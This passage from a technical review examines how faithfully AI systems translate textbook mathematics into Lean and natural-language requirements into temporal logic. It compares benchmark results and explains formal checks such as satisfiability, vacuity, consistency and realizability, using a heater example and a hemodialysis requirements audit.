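They therefore compared the rule with human judgement. Three reviewers, working blind, scored 59 translations by Aristotle, a Lean-based reasoning system from the company Harmonic. The rule's verdict matched the majority's on 54 (91.5%). The reviewers judged 44 of the 46 accepted outputs correct. Seven outputs compiled but failed the rule, and the reviewers judged four of these wrong. In a separate sample, one expert judged 67 of 70 accepted outputs from Zhang and colleagues' own system correct. The rule thus rarely accepts a wrong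 translation but does reject some correct ones.

The human verdicts are also imperfect. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the Aristotle cases, and two of the three reviewers were study authors. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had approved at least three unfaithful translations.

The main comparison covers eight systems, seven of which had one attempt at each statement and no tools. The eighth is an agent built on GPT-5.2. It can get a draft from a specialised model, search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. The table also includes two newer models, for which GPT-5.2 was the only grader. "Gap" is the compiling share minus the accepted share, in percentage points, and the last column gives the part of the gap due to real translation errors.

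| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
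| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.2 grading alone) | 94.3% | 83.3% | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (GPT-5.2 grading alone) | 96.0% | 83.3% | 12.8 | 1.3 |

Part of each gap comes from graders misjudging faithful translations or from faulty textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 statements because they were false as written, lacked needed context or relied on an undefined term. Three reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's outputs that compiled but failed the rule, and a majority confirmed 54 as mistranslations, which account for 23.8 points of the agent's 29.5-point gap.

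For the other systems, Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, sorted the rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its classifications. On 69 rejections that people had already labelled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 mistranslations, so it misses about one in six. For six of the seven single-attempt systems, it classed 78% to 100% of the gap as real errors. The seventh, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had only three rejections, one of which was a mistranslation.

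Compiling is much stronger evidence of a correct translation for some translators than for others. Among outputs that compiled, the rule accepted 62 of 65 from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 14 of 47 from Goedel-Prover. Lean applied the same test to both, so the models differ in how often they write a statement that type-checks but means the wrong thing.

Many of the errors were crude, such as statements that are true whatever their terms mean. Others take some mathematics to see. In one exercise, an analytic function g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition requires only that, for every loop in the domain, some shrinkable loop exists at the corresponding point. A loop that stays in one place always qualifies, so the condition excludes nothing. The compiled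 statement then implies that g(z) = z has a logarithm on the plane with zero removed, which is false.

### What error messages from Lean repair

The agent's large gap raises the question of which tool produced it. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent on every statement with all eight combinations of its three tools. Averaged over these combinations, the tools changed the results as follows, in percentage points:

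| Tool | Compiles | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's error messages | +49.3 | +27.2 | +22.1 |
| Searching the library and the web | +9.7 | +8.5 | +1.2 |
| Draft from a specialised model | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

Error messages did more than anything else to produce acceptable translations. Adding them alone raised the number of accepted statements from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the rule from 9 to 76. On average, nearly half of the gain in compilation came from outputs that the rule rejected. An error message can show that a name doesn't exist or that two types don't match. Lean accepts the result whether the agent finds the right name or replaces the part that failed with something simpler that has a different meaning.

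In runs with error messages, the rule accepted 83% of outputs after one or two steps but only 11.5% after 19 to 24 steps, so a long run was a warning sign. This does not show that each extra repair makes the translation worse, because harder statements probably take longer and the longest runs include some that never compiled.

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) followed individual problems to see which mistakes error messages help a translator fix. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 undergraduate problems into Lean twice, first in a single attempt and then with up to three retries after error messages. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each output with a reference formula. If an output did not compile, Opus judged whether it would be equivalent to the reference if the technical fault were fixed.

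| Outcome | Single attempt | With error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, equivalent to the reference | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, not equivalent | 16 | 10 |
| Fails to compile, otherwise equivalent | 61 | 41 |
| Fails to compile, not equivalent | 14 | 4 |

In the single attempt, 61 of the 75 outputs that failed to compile had the right meaning, so a type error is weak evidence that the model got the mathematics wrong. Often it had only used the wrong name for a library function. Repairing outputs of this kind accounted for 23 of the net gain of 36 successes.

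The number of outputs that compiled with the wrong meaning changed little, from 16 to 10, but they were mostly different problems. The second run got 14 of the original 16 right and introduced 8 new errors. Lean had reported no errors in the 16, so its messages can't have shown the model what to fix. More likely, the model wrote those statements differently the second time.

The remaining two were errors in the reference formulas. One problem asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. The reference instead sums n copies of 1/(n + 2), which gives n/(n + 2). DeepSeek had translated the problem correctly, and the reference had compiled despite its error.

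With error messages, wrong statements that compiled became slightly rarer in this study but much more common in Zhang and colleagues'. The translators' different starting points may explain this. At the first attempt, 60% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's statements compiled, and most of its failures were technical. Only 24% of GPT-5.2's compiled, so error messages helped it produce compiling versions of many statements that it may have been unable to express in Lean. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the judges and problems also differed.

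Dai, Yan and Lin also tried an intermediate form for Lean, with separate fields for objects, hypotheses and conclusion, and a converter of about 30 lines. The exact conversion gave no advantage over ordinary retries in this test, producing 129 equivalent statements against 131.

### Better translators and an older grader

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. For both models, more translations compiled than for the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools. GPT-5.2, grading alone, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own single attempts. It rejected 25 compiling translations from GPT-6 Astra and 29 from Opus 5.5. The two-stage review classed only 4 of these 54 as translation errors, one from Astra and three from Opus. It attributed 32 of the other rejections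 to the grader, 11 to defective textbook statements and 7 to both.

Some evidence against the grader does not depend on any reviewer's judgment. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two translations equivalent. One pair was identical word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the two copies scores of 10 and 2.

A short calculation shows why a rejection means less when the translator is good. Suppose a share e of a system's compiling outputs are unfaithful, and that the grader wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

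e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If f and m are both 10% and 30% of the outputs are unfaithful, 79% of the grader's rejections are real errors. With the same f and m but only 1% of the outputs unfaithful, 8% of its rejections are real errors, because false alarms on the many faithful outputs far outnumber correct rejections of the few unfaithful ones.

The four errors found among 54 rejections don't establish the new models' error rate, because nobody reviewed the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted, and some of those may be wrong too. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the rejected outputs five more times, most of the new grades accepted two of the four real errors, so the grader can miss such errors. Opus 5.5 also did the first stage of the review on its own translations. Because the textbooks are public, the statements may have been in both models' training data. Even so, the improvement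 over GPT-5.2's single attempts is very large.

The gap between compiling and accepted outputs can't be used as an error rate until someone has examined the rejections. Herald's gap is 11.5 points and Opus 5.5's is 12.8, but mistranslations account for 10.1 points of the first and 1.3 of the second. Reviewers confirmed that the GPT-5.2 agent's 23.8 points were real errors, but that figure doesn't predict how often a current model makes errors on textbook mathematics.

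The same caution applies to the temporal-logic results, which come from models much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, including GPT-4o and NeuroNL2LTL's three-billion-parameter encoder. Newer models probably do better on LTL too, although performance on published textbook exercises is a poor predictor of performance on an engineer's private requirements.

Better translators make fewer mistakes for type checking to miss, but the check is no better at detecting errors in meaning. In Opus 5.5's clearest error, the task was to state a formula for the number of essentially different groups of a certain kind with n elements. The statement compiled, but Lean had filled in the same standard multiplication for every group. The statement therefore counted all the groups as one and equated the formula with 1 for every n, although the formula gives 2 for n = 4.

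## Checking that a formula is satisfiable and non-trivial

A formula that parses is still useless as a requirement if it is a contradiction, which every system fails, or a tautology, which every system passes. Spot can detect both defects from the formula alone.

### Searching an automaton

Both tests build a Büchi automaton for a formula and then search it. Two states are enough for candidate A, G(o → (¬h W c)). The automaton starts in the "idle" state and reads the values of o, h and c one step at a time.

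- **From idle:** if the door does not open, or if it opens and is closed within the same step, the automaton stays idle. If the door opens and is not yet closed, and the heater is off, it moves to "waiting".
- **From waiting:** if the door is closed, the automaton goes back to idle. If the door is not closed and the heater is off, it stays in waiting.
- **Otherwise** it has no move and rejects the sequence. This happens when the heater is on at an opening, or later during the wait, and the door is not closed.

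Both states in A's automaton are accepting, so it accepts every sequence it can keep reading forever. B's automaton has the same states and moves, but only idle is accepting. If the door opens and nobody ever closes it, the run stays in waiting forever, so A's automaton accepts the sequence and B's rejects it.

The automaton accepts some infinite sequence exactly when it has a loop that is reachable from the start state and passes through an accepting state. Repeating the loop forever produces an accepted sequence. Conversely, because the number of states is finite, a run that visits accepting states infinitely often must return to one of them, which makes a loop. Searching the finite graph for such a loop therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable. If there is no such loop, the formula is a contradiction, and if the automaton for its negation has none, the formula is a tautology.

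A model checker can do the same job, as Rozier and Vardi explain in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*. The user gives it a "universal model", a machine that allows every possible behaviour, and asks whether the negation of the formula always holds. Any counterexample is a behaviour that satisfies the formula. They also note that the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This matters most for large sets of requirements, since the search is trivial for a single sentence like the heater's.

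All four heater candidates pass, as two behaviours show. A, B, C and D are all true if nothing ever happens, so that o, h and c are false at every step. All four are false if the door opens at every step, the heater is always on and the door is never closed. Each formula therefore allows at least one behaviour and forbids at least one, which is all the two tests establish.

Small changes to A produce formulas that fail:

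- **G(o → (¬h W o))** has one wrong atom, o where c should be. The wait for o ends at the very step that starts it, so every behaviour satisfies the formula. Its negation would need a step at which o is both true and false.
- **G(o ∧ (¬h U ¬o))** has "and" in place of the arrow, and ¬o standing for "the door is closed". It requires the door to open at every step and also requires a step at which the door does not open, so it is a contradiction.

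Spot treats atoms as letters, unconnected to any real door. The only behaviours that violate C have the door opening at every step for ever, which no ordinary door does. C is therefore logically non-trivial but excludes nothing that could happen in the room. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, had the opposite problem when they wrote tasks for a wheeled robot. They discarded "Eventually be in the blue region and the green region" because the two regions do not overlap, although the formula is satisfiable in LTL. Spot cannot detect either problem until somebody supplies the relevant facts about the door or the floor.

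Rozier and Vardi mention a more demanding test, *realizability*, which checks whether some system could satisfy the formula whatever its surroundings do. A controller that switches only the heater cannot guarantee B, because somebody may open the door and never close it. It can guarantee A, C and D by leaving the heater off permanently. The test would therefore reject B, but it would still pass C and D along with A. It also takes much more computation, and the engineer has to say first which atoms the system controls.

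### Two meanings out of 2^(2^n)

The tests remove very few of the possible meanings. Consider formulas without temporal operators. With n atoms there are 2^n combinations of true and false, and a formula's meaning consists of the combinations that make it true. Each combination is either in or out, so there are

2^(2^n)

formulas of which no two are equivalent. For n = 3 that is 2^8 = 256. Exactly one of these meanings is a contradiction and exactly one is a tautology, so 254 remain. For n = 4, 65,534 of 65,536 remain. With temporal operators there are infinitely many meanings even for one atom, since "p now", "p at the next step", "p two steps from now" and so on all differ, and the tests still remove only two.

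How useful the tests are depends on how often a given translator produces a contradiction or a tautology, which has to be measured. If a translator's mistakes were random picks from the 256 meanings, less than 1% of them would be one of these two. But real translators write strings of symbols, and many different slips lead to the same two meanings, as the single wrong letter in the tautology above does.

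### What the tests caught in NeuroNL2LTL

Quansah and Bonnah measured this on a corpus of 218,871 requirements with reference formulas. Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026) describe in *VERIFY* how they built it. A program enumerated LTL formulas, Spot screened out contradictions and tautologies, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 invented a meaning for each atom and wrote a matching English requirement. They found errors in fewer than 1% of the 10,000 entries they reviewed by hand. Because every reference formula passed both tests, an output that fails either one cannot be equivalent to its reference.

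Quansah and Bonnah kept a tenth of the corpus for testing, and 72.2% of NeuroNL2LTL's outputs on it did not match the reference. They sorted these errors as follows.

| Wrong output | Share of errors | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 8.7% | yes |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | yes |
| Tautology | 7.4% | yes |
| Satisfiable and non-trivial, but not equivalent to the reference | 71.6% | no |

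Contradictions and tautologies make up almost a fifth of the errors, so the two tests catch far more errors than we would expect from the count of meanings, though they still miss most of them.

The table's breakdown of errors is inconsistent with the overall rates, so the two cannot describe the same outputs. Overall, 86.2% of outputs pass every check and 27.8% match the reference, which leaves 58.4% that pass but are wrong. These make up 81% of all errors, compared with 71.6% in the table. The safest reading is that the parser and Spot together stop between about 19% and 28% of this system's errors.

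Outputs for complicated requirements fail more often. Multiplying the rates that Quansah and Bonnah give for each stage yields an overall pass rate of about 92% when the reference formula is at most four levels deep, and about 75% when it is thirteen or more.

They also examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed. The last column of the table below gives heater formulas with corresponding mistakes, and each of these also passes both tests.

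| Type of error | Share | A similar mistake with the heater |
|---|---|---|
| An operator covers the wrong part of the formula | 41% | C, in which "always" covers only the opening |
| One temporal operator in place of another | 28% | B, with U for W |
| Wrong, missing or invented atoms | 17% | G(¬h W c), which omits the opening and so allows the heater on only while the door is closed |
| Atoms used against their definitions | 9% | G(c → (¬h W o)), which exchanges "opens" and "closed" and so keeps the heater off while the door is shut |
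| Other | 5% | |

These shares should be read with some caution, because *VERIFY* gives exactly the same five percentages for 100 errors by a different model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, except that the last 5% there are formulas that do not parse. Even if both models had the same underlying tendencies, two independent samples of 100 would match in all five categories less than once in a thousand times, so it would be unwise to count the two tables as separate confirmations. There is better evidence that misplaced scope is the most common mistake, since Danso and colleagues also found this with other models and other sentences.

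Some of the 28% may not be mistakes. In the introduction to *VERIFY*, Quansah and colleagues use U to translate a requirement that security lights stay on "until the door is closed". A translator that chose W would be marked wrong against that formula, although the English also permits W. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices can matter by running a translator based on a 14-billion-parameter model on the 36 difficult sentences that Cosler and colleagues had collected from experts. The translator got 50% right when only the expert's own meaning counted, and 64% when other plausible readings also counted.

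### Results from newer translators

The 27.8% does not describe current translators. NeuroNL2LTL's encoder is small, and Quansah and Bonnah compared the system with general-purpose models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which scored between 7% and 15%. NeuroNL2LTL may not have been the best system on its own corpus. In *VERIFY*, a fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder reached 31.5% with no filter or repair module, though the two studies divided the corpus into training and test sets differently.

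Later evaluations used stronger models. Danso and colleagues took 56 security requirements from the same corpus, lightly tidied the wording and supplied the atoms. Bayat and colleagues used Spot to generate 897 different random formulas, some very large. They added 578 rewritten versions and produced four English sentences for each formula, 5,900 in all. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) chose 15 requirements from seven real specification documents and asked six models to translate each one five times.

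| Test | Translator | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 56 security requirements (Danso and colleagues) | Claude 4.5 | 38% to 59%, depending on the prompt |
| 5,900 sentences from generated formulas (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% to 69% |
| The same | GPT-5.5 | 63% to 67% |
| Robot tasks in a room with coloured regions (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| 15 requirements from real documents (Newcomb and Ochoa) | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
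| The same | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |

The rows are not comparable because Newcomb and Ochoa judged the formulas by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement, whereas Bayat and colleagues counted only formulas that Spot found equivalent to a single reference. The generated formulas are also stranger than those an engineer is likely to write. Translation succeeded less often as the formulas became more complicated, and the size of a formula's Büchi automaton predicted failure better than the length of the English sentence did.

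Some of the English sentences in the benchmark were themselves faulty. Bayat and colleagues inspected the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote some of them. They changed 29% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark, and average success then rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Because they inspected only those sentences, their procedure could raise the scores but would miss any faulty sentence that a model had got right by luck.

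The newer models are still much better than those of 2024, and even they are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which made few translation errors on the textbook mathematics. None of these three studies reports what share of a strong model's mistakes the two tests would catch.

About a quarter of Newcomb and Ochoa's 450 formulas were wrong. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. Only two cases involved bad syntax, and their list of errors has no entry for contradictions or tautologies. They did not test satisfiability, so a few such formulas may be listed under other headings, but a formula that omits a condition is usually still satisfiable and non-trivial.

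The hardest requirement for the models allows a manual override except during two special operating conditions, and only 5 of 30 attempts translated it correctly. One model's formula permits manual override at the next step whenever automatic control is selected and neither condition holds. It never forbids an override while one of the conditions holds, which is what the requirement was meant to do. Newcomb and Ochoa attribute this recurring mistake to a reversed implication and note that the formula looks plausible at first sight. It also passes both of Spot's tests, because a system that never selects automatic control satisfies it and a system that blocks an ordinary override violates it.

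### When a faithful translation fails

Quansah and Bonnah describe satisfiability and non-triviality as "necessary but not sufficient conditions for correctness". The surviving errors show that the conditions are not sufficient. For most requirements, the author wants to allow some behaviours and rule out others. A faithful formula is then true of exactly the behaviours the author wants and false of the rest, so it passes both checks. Any formula that fails either check is therefore unfaithful, which makes the conditions necessary for these requirements.

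The argument depends on its opening assumption. If an engineer writes a requirement that contradicts itself, an exact translation will also be a contradiction, and Spot will reject it even though it is correct. The same happens with an empty requirement such as "The heater shall always be either on or off." Its exact translation is G(h ∨ ¬h), a tautology. The engineer may have wanted to exclude a faulty half-powered condition, but no formula can express that when h is the only atom for the heater, so the translator is not at fault.

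A contradictory formula often cannot match anyone's intent, even if it matches the text, because people don't usually intend the impossible. This supports Rozier and Vardi's claim that if a property is valid or unsatisfiable, "this must be due to an error". But they are discussing specifications in general, and the error may lie anywhere, including in the requirement. A failed test is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but not that the translator caused it. A bad translation needs another attempt, while a contradictory requirement has to go back to its author.

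Even the weaker claim holds only for requirements. A mathematician who has a theorem translated hopes that its negation is unsatisfiable, so a non-triviality test would reject every true theorem. When someone asks a solver whether a timetable can satisfy all of a school's constraints, "unsatisfiable" may also be the correct and useful answer.

LTLGuard, the system that Andresel and colleagues describe, shows how hard it can be to tell the causes apart. It translates requirements with small models and sends the result to a satisfiability checker called BLACK. If the formula is a contradiction, BLACK returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a part of the formula that is already contradictory by itself. Andresel and colleagues gave it three sentences to translate together: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The output was

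G(request → F granted) ∧ G(¬granted) ∧ F(request).

This translation is faithful, and the formula is contradictory because the sentences together are contradictory. Removing any one of its three parts makes the formula satisfiable.

When they changed the middle sentence to "no request shall be granted", the output became

G(request → F granted) ∧ G(¬request) ∧ F(request).

The middle part now means that nobody ever makes a request, which is a mistranslation. BLACK again reports a contradiction, this time between the last two parts alone. Andresel and colleagues take this as evidence that satisfiability checking helps to detect translation errors. But in this example the verdict alone could not have revealed the error, because the correct translation is also contradictory. The core is more helpful because it contains only two short formulas, and anyone who compares G(¬request) with "no request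 shall be granted" can see the mistake. Without the first sentence, the verdict alone would have been informative, because "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made" are compatible, so a contradiction between their translations would have to come from the translator.

Two other wordings produced a different failure. The system translated each sentence correctly but joined the results with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula passes a satisfiability test, but it is a tautology, because if nobody ever makes a request, "every request is eventually granted" is true, and if somebody does, "some request will be made" is true. Spot's test of the negation would have detected this, which is a good reason to run both tests.

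A formula can also pass these checks and still contain a contradiction. Rozier and Vardi state that the pattern "always, if b₁, then eventually b₂" is unsatisfiable if b₂ is a contradiction. That is a slip, because any behaviour in which b₁ never happens satisfies the formula. For example, if b₁ is "the door opens" and b₂ is "the door is closed and not closed", the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, but it requires that the door never open. Detecting this kind of vacuity means testing the condition separately.

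Benchmarks provide little evidence of how translators handle contradictory requirements. *VERIFY* and Bayat and colleagues' collection contain only formulas that had already passed both the satisfiability and non-triviality checks, so any translation that fails either check is wrong. An engineer's documents may contain requirements that would fail these checks even when translated correctly.

The difference matters most in systems that try to repair the formulas they reject. NeuroNL2LTL's repair module used simple edits to rescue 62% of the formulas that had failed Spot's tests. LTLGuard shows the engineer which requirements conflict, but it also returns the unsatisfiable core to the model to try to resolve the conflict automatically. Such repairs may bring a formula closer to the requirement if the requirement is consistent. But if it is contradictory, the tests reject any translation that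 matches the text, so a repaired formula that passes no longer means what the engineer wrote.

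## Checking a formula against its neighbours and trusted rules

Candidate C passes Spot's tests because Spot has no information that a door can't open at every step. A solver can use such facts if somebody writes them down, and it can also use the other requirements in the same document. Let K be a formula that states known facts, here ¬G o, "the door does not open at every step". Let R be the rest of the requirements, here a frost rule, G(f → h), which requires the heater to be on (h) whenever the room is below freezing (f). Four of the checks below test whether some combination of K, R and the new formula φ is satisfiable. Realizability is harder to check because it concerns what a controller can guarantee.

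In the table, a formula fails a check if the answer to the question is no.

| Check | Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Is K satisfiable together with the requirement's condition? | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Violability | Is K ∧ ¬φ satisfiable? | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Joint consistency | Is K ∧ R ∧ φ satisfiable? | passes | passes | passes | passes |
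| Redundancy | Is K ∧ R ∧ ¬φ satisfiable? | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Realizability | Can a controller that switches only the heater guarantee φ? | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Adding one fact is enough to reveal the error in C. D passes all five checks, even though it lets the heater come back on one step after the door opens, while the door is still open.

### Vacuity and violability

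Vacuity first drew attention in hardware verification. A model checker may confirm that a chip design grants every request only because the design never issues one. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM, were the first to treat the problem formally, in the 1990s. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. That figure describes specifications that people wrote for circuits, so it can't be applied to neural translators, but it does show that vacuous passes can be common.

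The IBM method covered a limited class of formulas. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to CTL*, a much larger temporal logic, and to every part of a formula. Their method checks whether each part affects the formula's truth in the system. It also generates an "interesting witness" that an engineer can inspect, such as a run in which a request occurs and the formula holds.

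These methods need a system to examine, and a newly translated requirement often has none. The simplest substitute is to check whether the requirement's condition could arise given the known facts, K. For a requirement of the form G(p → q), this means checking whether K ∧ F p is satisfiable. C's condition is G o, which K rules out, so C is vacuous. Because the check leaves out q, a translation with the right condition passes whatever its consequence. For example, it passes G(o → h), which requires the heater to be on whenever the door is open.

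Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, describe a broader test that needs neither a system nor a list of facts. It replaces one part of the formula φ with a new atom x, which may take any value at any step, to give φ′. If φ ∧ ¬φ′ is unsatisfiable, that part of φ makes no difference. One of their examples is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

The formula mentions "busy" but requires only that grants keep coming, busy or not. A translator could plausibly produce it from a sentence meant to treat busy periods differently. The simpler tests don't detect the problem, because the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, and both its conditions can arise. D passes even the broader test, since both of its atoms matter.

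Violability is non-triviality with the known facts K taken into account. If K ∧ ¬φ is satisfiable, the solver also returns an example behaviour that breaks φ. For D, the example might show the heater on as the door opens. That behaviour usually breaks A too, so an engineer who wants A will probably agree that it is a violation.

### Consistency and redundancy

Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, point out that requirements can be satisfiable individually but not together, so a tool should test the whole set as well as each formula. The consistency checker that Andresel and colleagues built into LTLGuard tests sets in this way. Large conjunctions are hard to check, however. When Rozier and Vardi tested the programs then available for turning LTL into automata, most were research prototypes that often returned wrong results without warning on difficult inputs. They considered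 only Spot to be of industrial quality. A backend that is sound in theory may therefore still need testing.

Requirements are jointly consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies them all. A and the frost rule are consistent because the room may never freeze, but they conflict if somebody opens the door in freezing weather. Two queries are needed to find this conflict. The first, K ∧ F(o ∧ ¬c ∧ f), is satisfiable, so the situation can arise. The second adds A and the frost rule to that formula and is unsatisfiable, so no behaviour in which the situation arises obeys both requirements.

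The coding tool Kiro runs a check of this kind. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model translates the requirements into SMT-LIB, and a solver looks for two rules that can apply in the same situation but require incompatible results. The user then decides which rule should take precedence.

The answers depend on the background facts in K, which in Kiro are also written by the language model. Kiro prompts the model for these facts several times and keeps the ones that recur often enough. If a fact is missing, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it, the solver may report conflicts in situations that never occur. A false fact can hide a conflict. If K wrongly stated that nobody opens the door in freezing weather, the solver would not report the conflict between A and the frost rule.

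Even with a perfect K, a consistency check cannot catch a formula whose only fault is that it is too weak, because any behaviour that satisfies K, R and the faithful formula also satisfies K, R and any weaker formula. For example, C is weaker than A, so C is consistent with every set of requirements that A is consistent with.

A redundancy check tests whether the other requirements already enforce the new one. Suppose the document already contains A, and a second sentence says that the heater must wait one more step after the door is closed. If the translator drops the extra step, it produces A again, and the solver finds that K ∧ A ∧ ¬A is unsatisfiable, which gives the engineer a reason to look at the second sentence. But people also repeat requirements on purpose, so a redundant formula may be faithful. The check would also miss an incorrect two-step wait, because that formula would not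 be redundant.

### Realizability

A satisfiable set of requirements may still be impossible to implement, because a controller has to act as events arrive, without choosing them or knowing what comes next. Realizability is defined as a game in which, at each step, the surroundings set o, c and f, and the controller responds by setting h. The requirements are realizable if the controller has a strategy that satisfies them whatever the surroundings do.

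A and the frost rule together fail this test, although each passes alone. If the door opens in freezing weather and is not closed at that step, neither value of h satisfies both formulas. Somebody must decide whether frost or an open door takes priority. The failure does not mean that the translator made a mistake, because both formulas may match the document exactly.

B is unrealizable even by itself, but it may still be faithful if the engineer was counting on a motor to close the door. In that case, the remedy is to state that assumption, which gives G(o → F c) → B. This formula is realizable because the controller can leave the heater off.

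Realizability is also much harder to check. According to Fisman and colleagues, checking LTL satisfiability takes memory polynomial in the formula's length n, while checking realizability can take doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2^n). Like a consistency check, a realizability check never rejects a formula merely for being too weak, because a strategy that guarantees one formula also guarantees every weaker one.

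### An audit of 64 medical requirements

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, ran most of these checks on a published set of 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Their system, VERIMED, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the whole set and a fixed list of 85 variables, such as pressures, flow rates and alarm states. The model translated the requirements into SMT-LIB formulas, which the solver Z3 then examined. The formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so VERIMED only approximates a requirement such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". VERIMED does not test realizability.

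Z3 accepted the first translation of the set and found it consistent. None of the 39 conditional requirements was vacuous, and all 64 requirements were violable. Two were redundant:

- One requirement stops the blood pump and sounds an alarm if the venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit.
- One requirement switches the machine to bypass mode if the conductivity of the dialysis fluid goes beyond permissible limits. Another states that the conductivity parameter must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm.

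In both pairs, the second requirement makes the first one's condition impossible. VERIMED's vacuity check missed this because it uses only the background facts. If it had also used the other requirements, the first requirement in each pair would have failed the check.

Read literally, the formulas describe a machine that never needs its alarm for low venous pressure, which probably nobody meant. In the second pair, the range may apply to the value staff set, while bypass mode responds to the value a sensor measures.

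Two more requirements support this reading. They have the same wording as the conductivity pair but concern temperature, with a range of 33 to 40°C. If the model had encoded both pairs in the same way, the requirement to switch to bypass mode at a bad temperature would also have been redundant, but Z3 did not flag it. The model must therefore have encoded the two pairs differently, and at least one of the encodings is worth checking again. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review the requirements, since one of them may be too strong.

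### Altered requirements

To test how sensitive the translation was, Hall and Eiers prepared 256 altered requirements, 64 for each of four kinds of fault. They based the faults, such as wrong limits and missing conditions on a change of mode, on reports of incidents with hemodialysis machines. An alteration counted as detected if Z3 could distinguish it from the model's translation of the original requirement. VERIMED detected 249 of the 256, or 97.3%.

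This is a good result for sensitivity to change, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. A translator that returned ¬φ whenever the faithful formula was φ would mistranslate every requirement. It would still detect exactly as many alterations as a perfect translator, because two negated formulas are equivalent exactly when the formulas without the negations are equivalent.

The seven misses are more informative about the translation. If an alteration changes a requirement's meaning but the translator still produces an equivalent formula, its translation of at least one of the two versions must be wrong.

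In another experiment, Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty English version of each requirement by hand. They had the model translate it and replaced the original in the set with the result. All 64 faulty sets remained consistent. One original requirement calls for a disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and the faulty version calls for the opposite. A machine with fluid at 37°C satisfies both versions, so both pass the consistency check.

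VERIMED still detected 63 of the 64 faults, all by comparing the faulty formula with the original. The 85 variables could not express the difference in the remaining case. In ordinary use, an engineer whose document contains the faulty sentence has no correct original to compare it with. Of the methods in this experiment, the engineer could use only the consistency check, which caught none of the faults.

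### Rules that are already formal

A backend can prove something definite about a formula's content if the engineer already has a formal rule ψ that they trust. The check, called language inclusion, asks whether every behaviour that φ allows also satisfies ψ:

⟦φ⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, or equivalently, φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.

If the answer is yes, any system that meets φ also obeys ψ, whatever the requirement's author meant and however badly the translator misread the rest of the sentence.

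For the heater, suppose a safety department supplies the rule

G((o ∧ ¬c ∧ X ¬c) → X ¬h),

where X means "at the next step". If the door opens and is closed neither then nor one step later, the heater must be off at that later step. A respects the rule. D does not, and the solver can return a behaviour in which the heater comes on at step 2 while the door is still open. So this check catches the one candidate that passed all the others.

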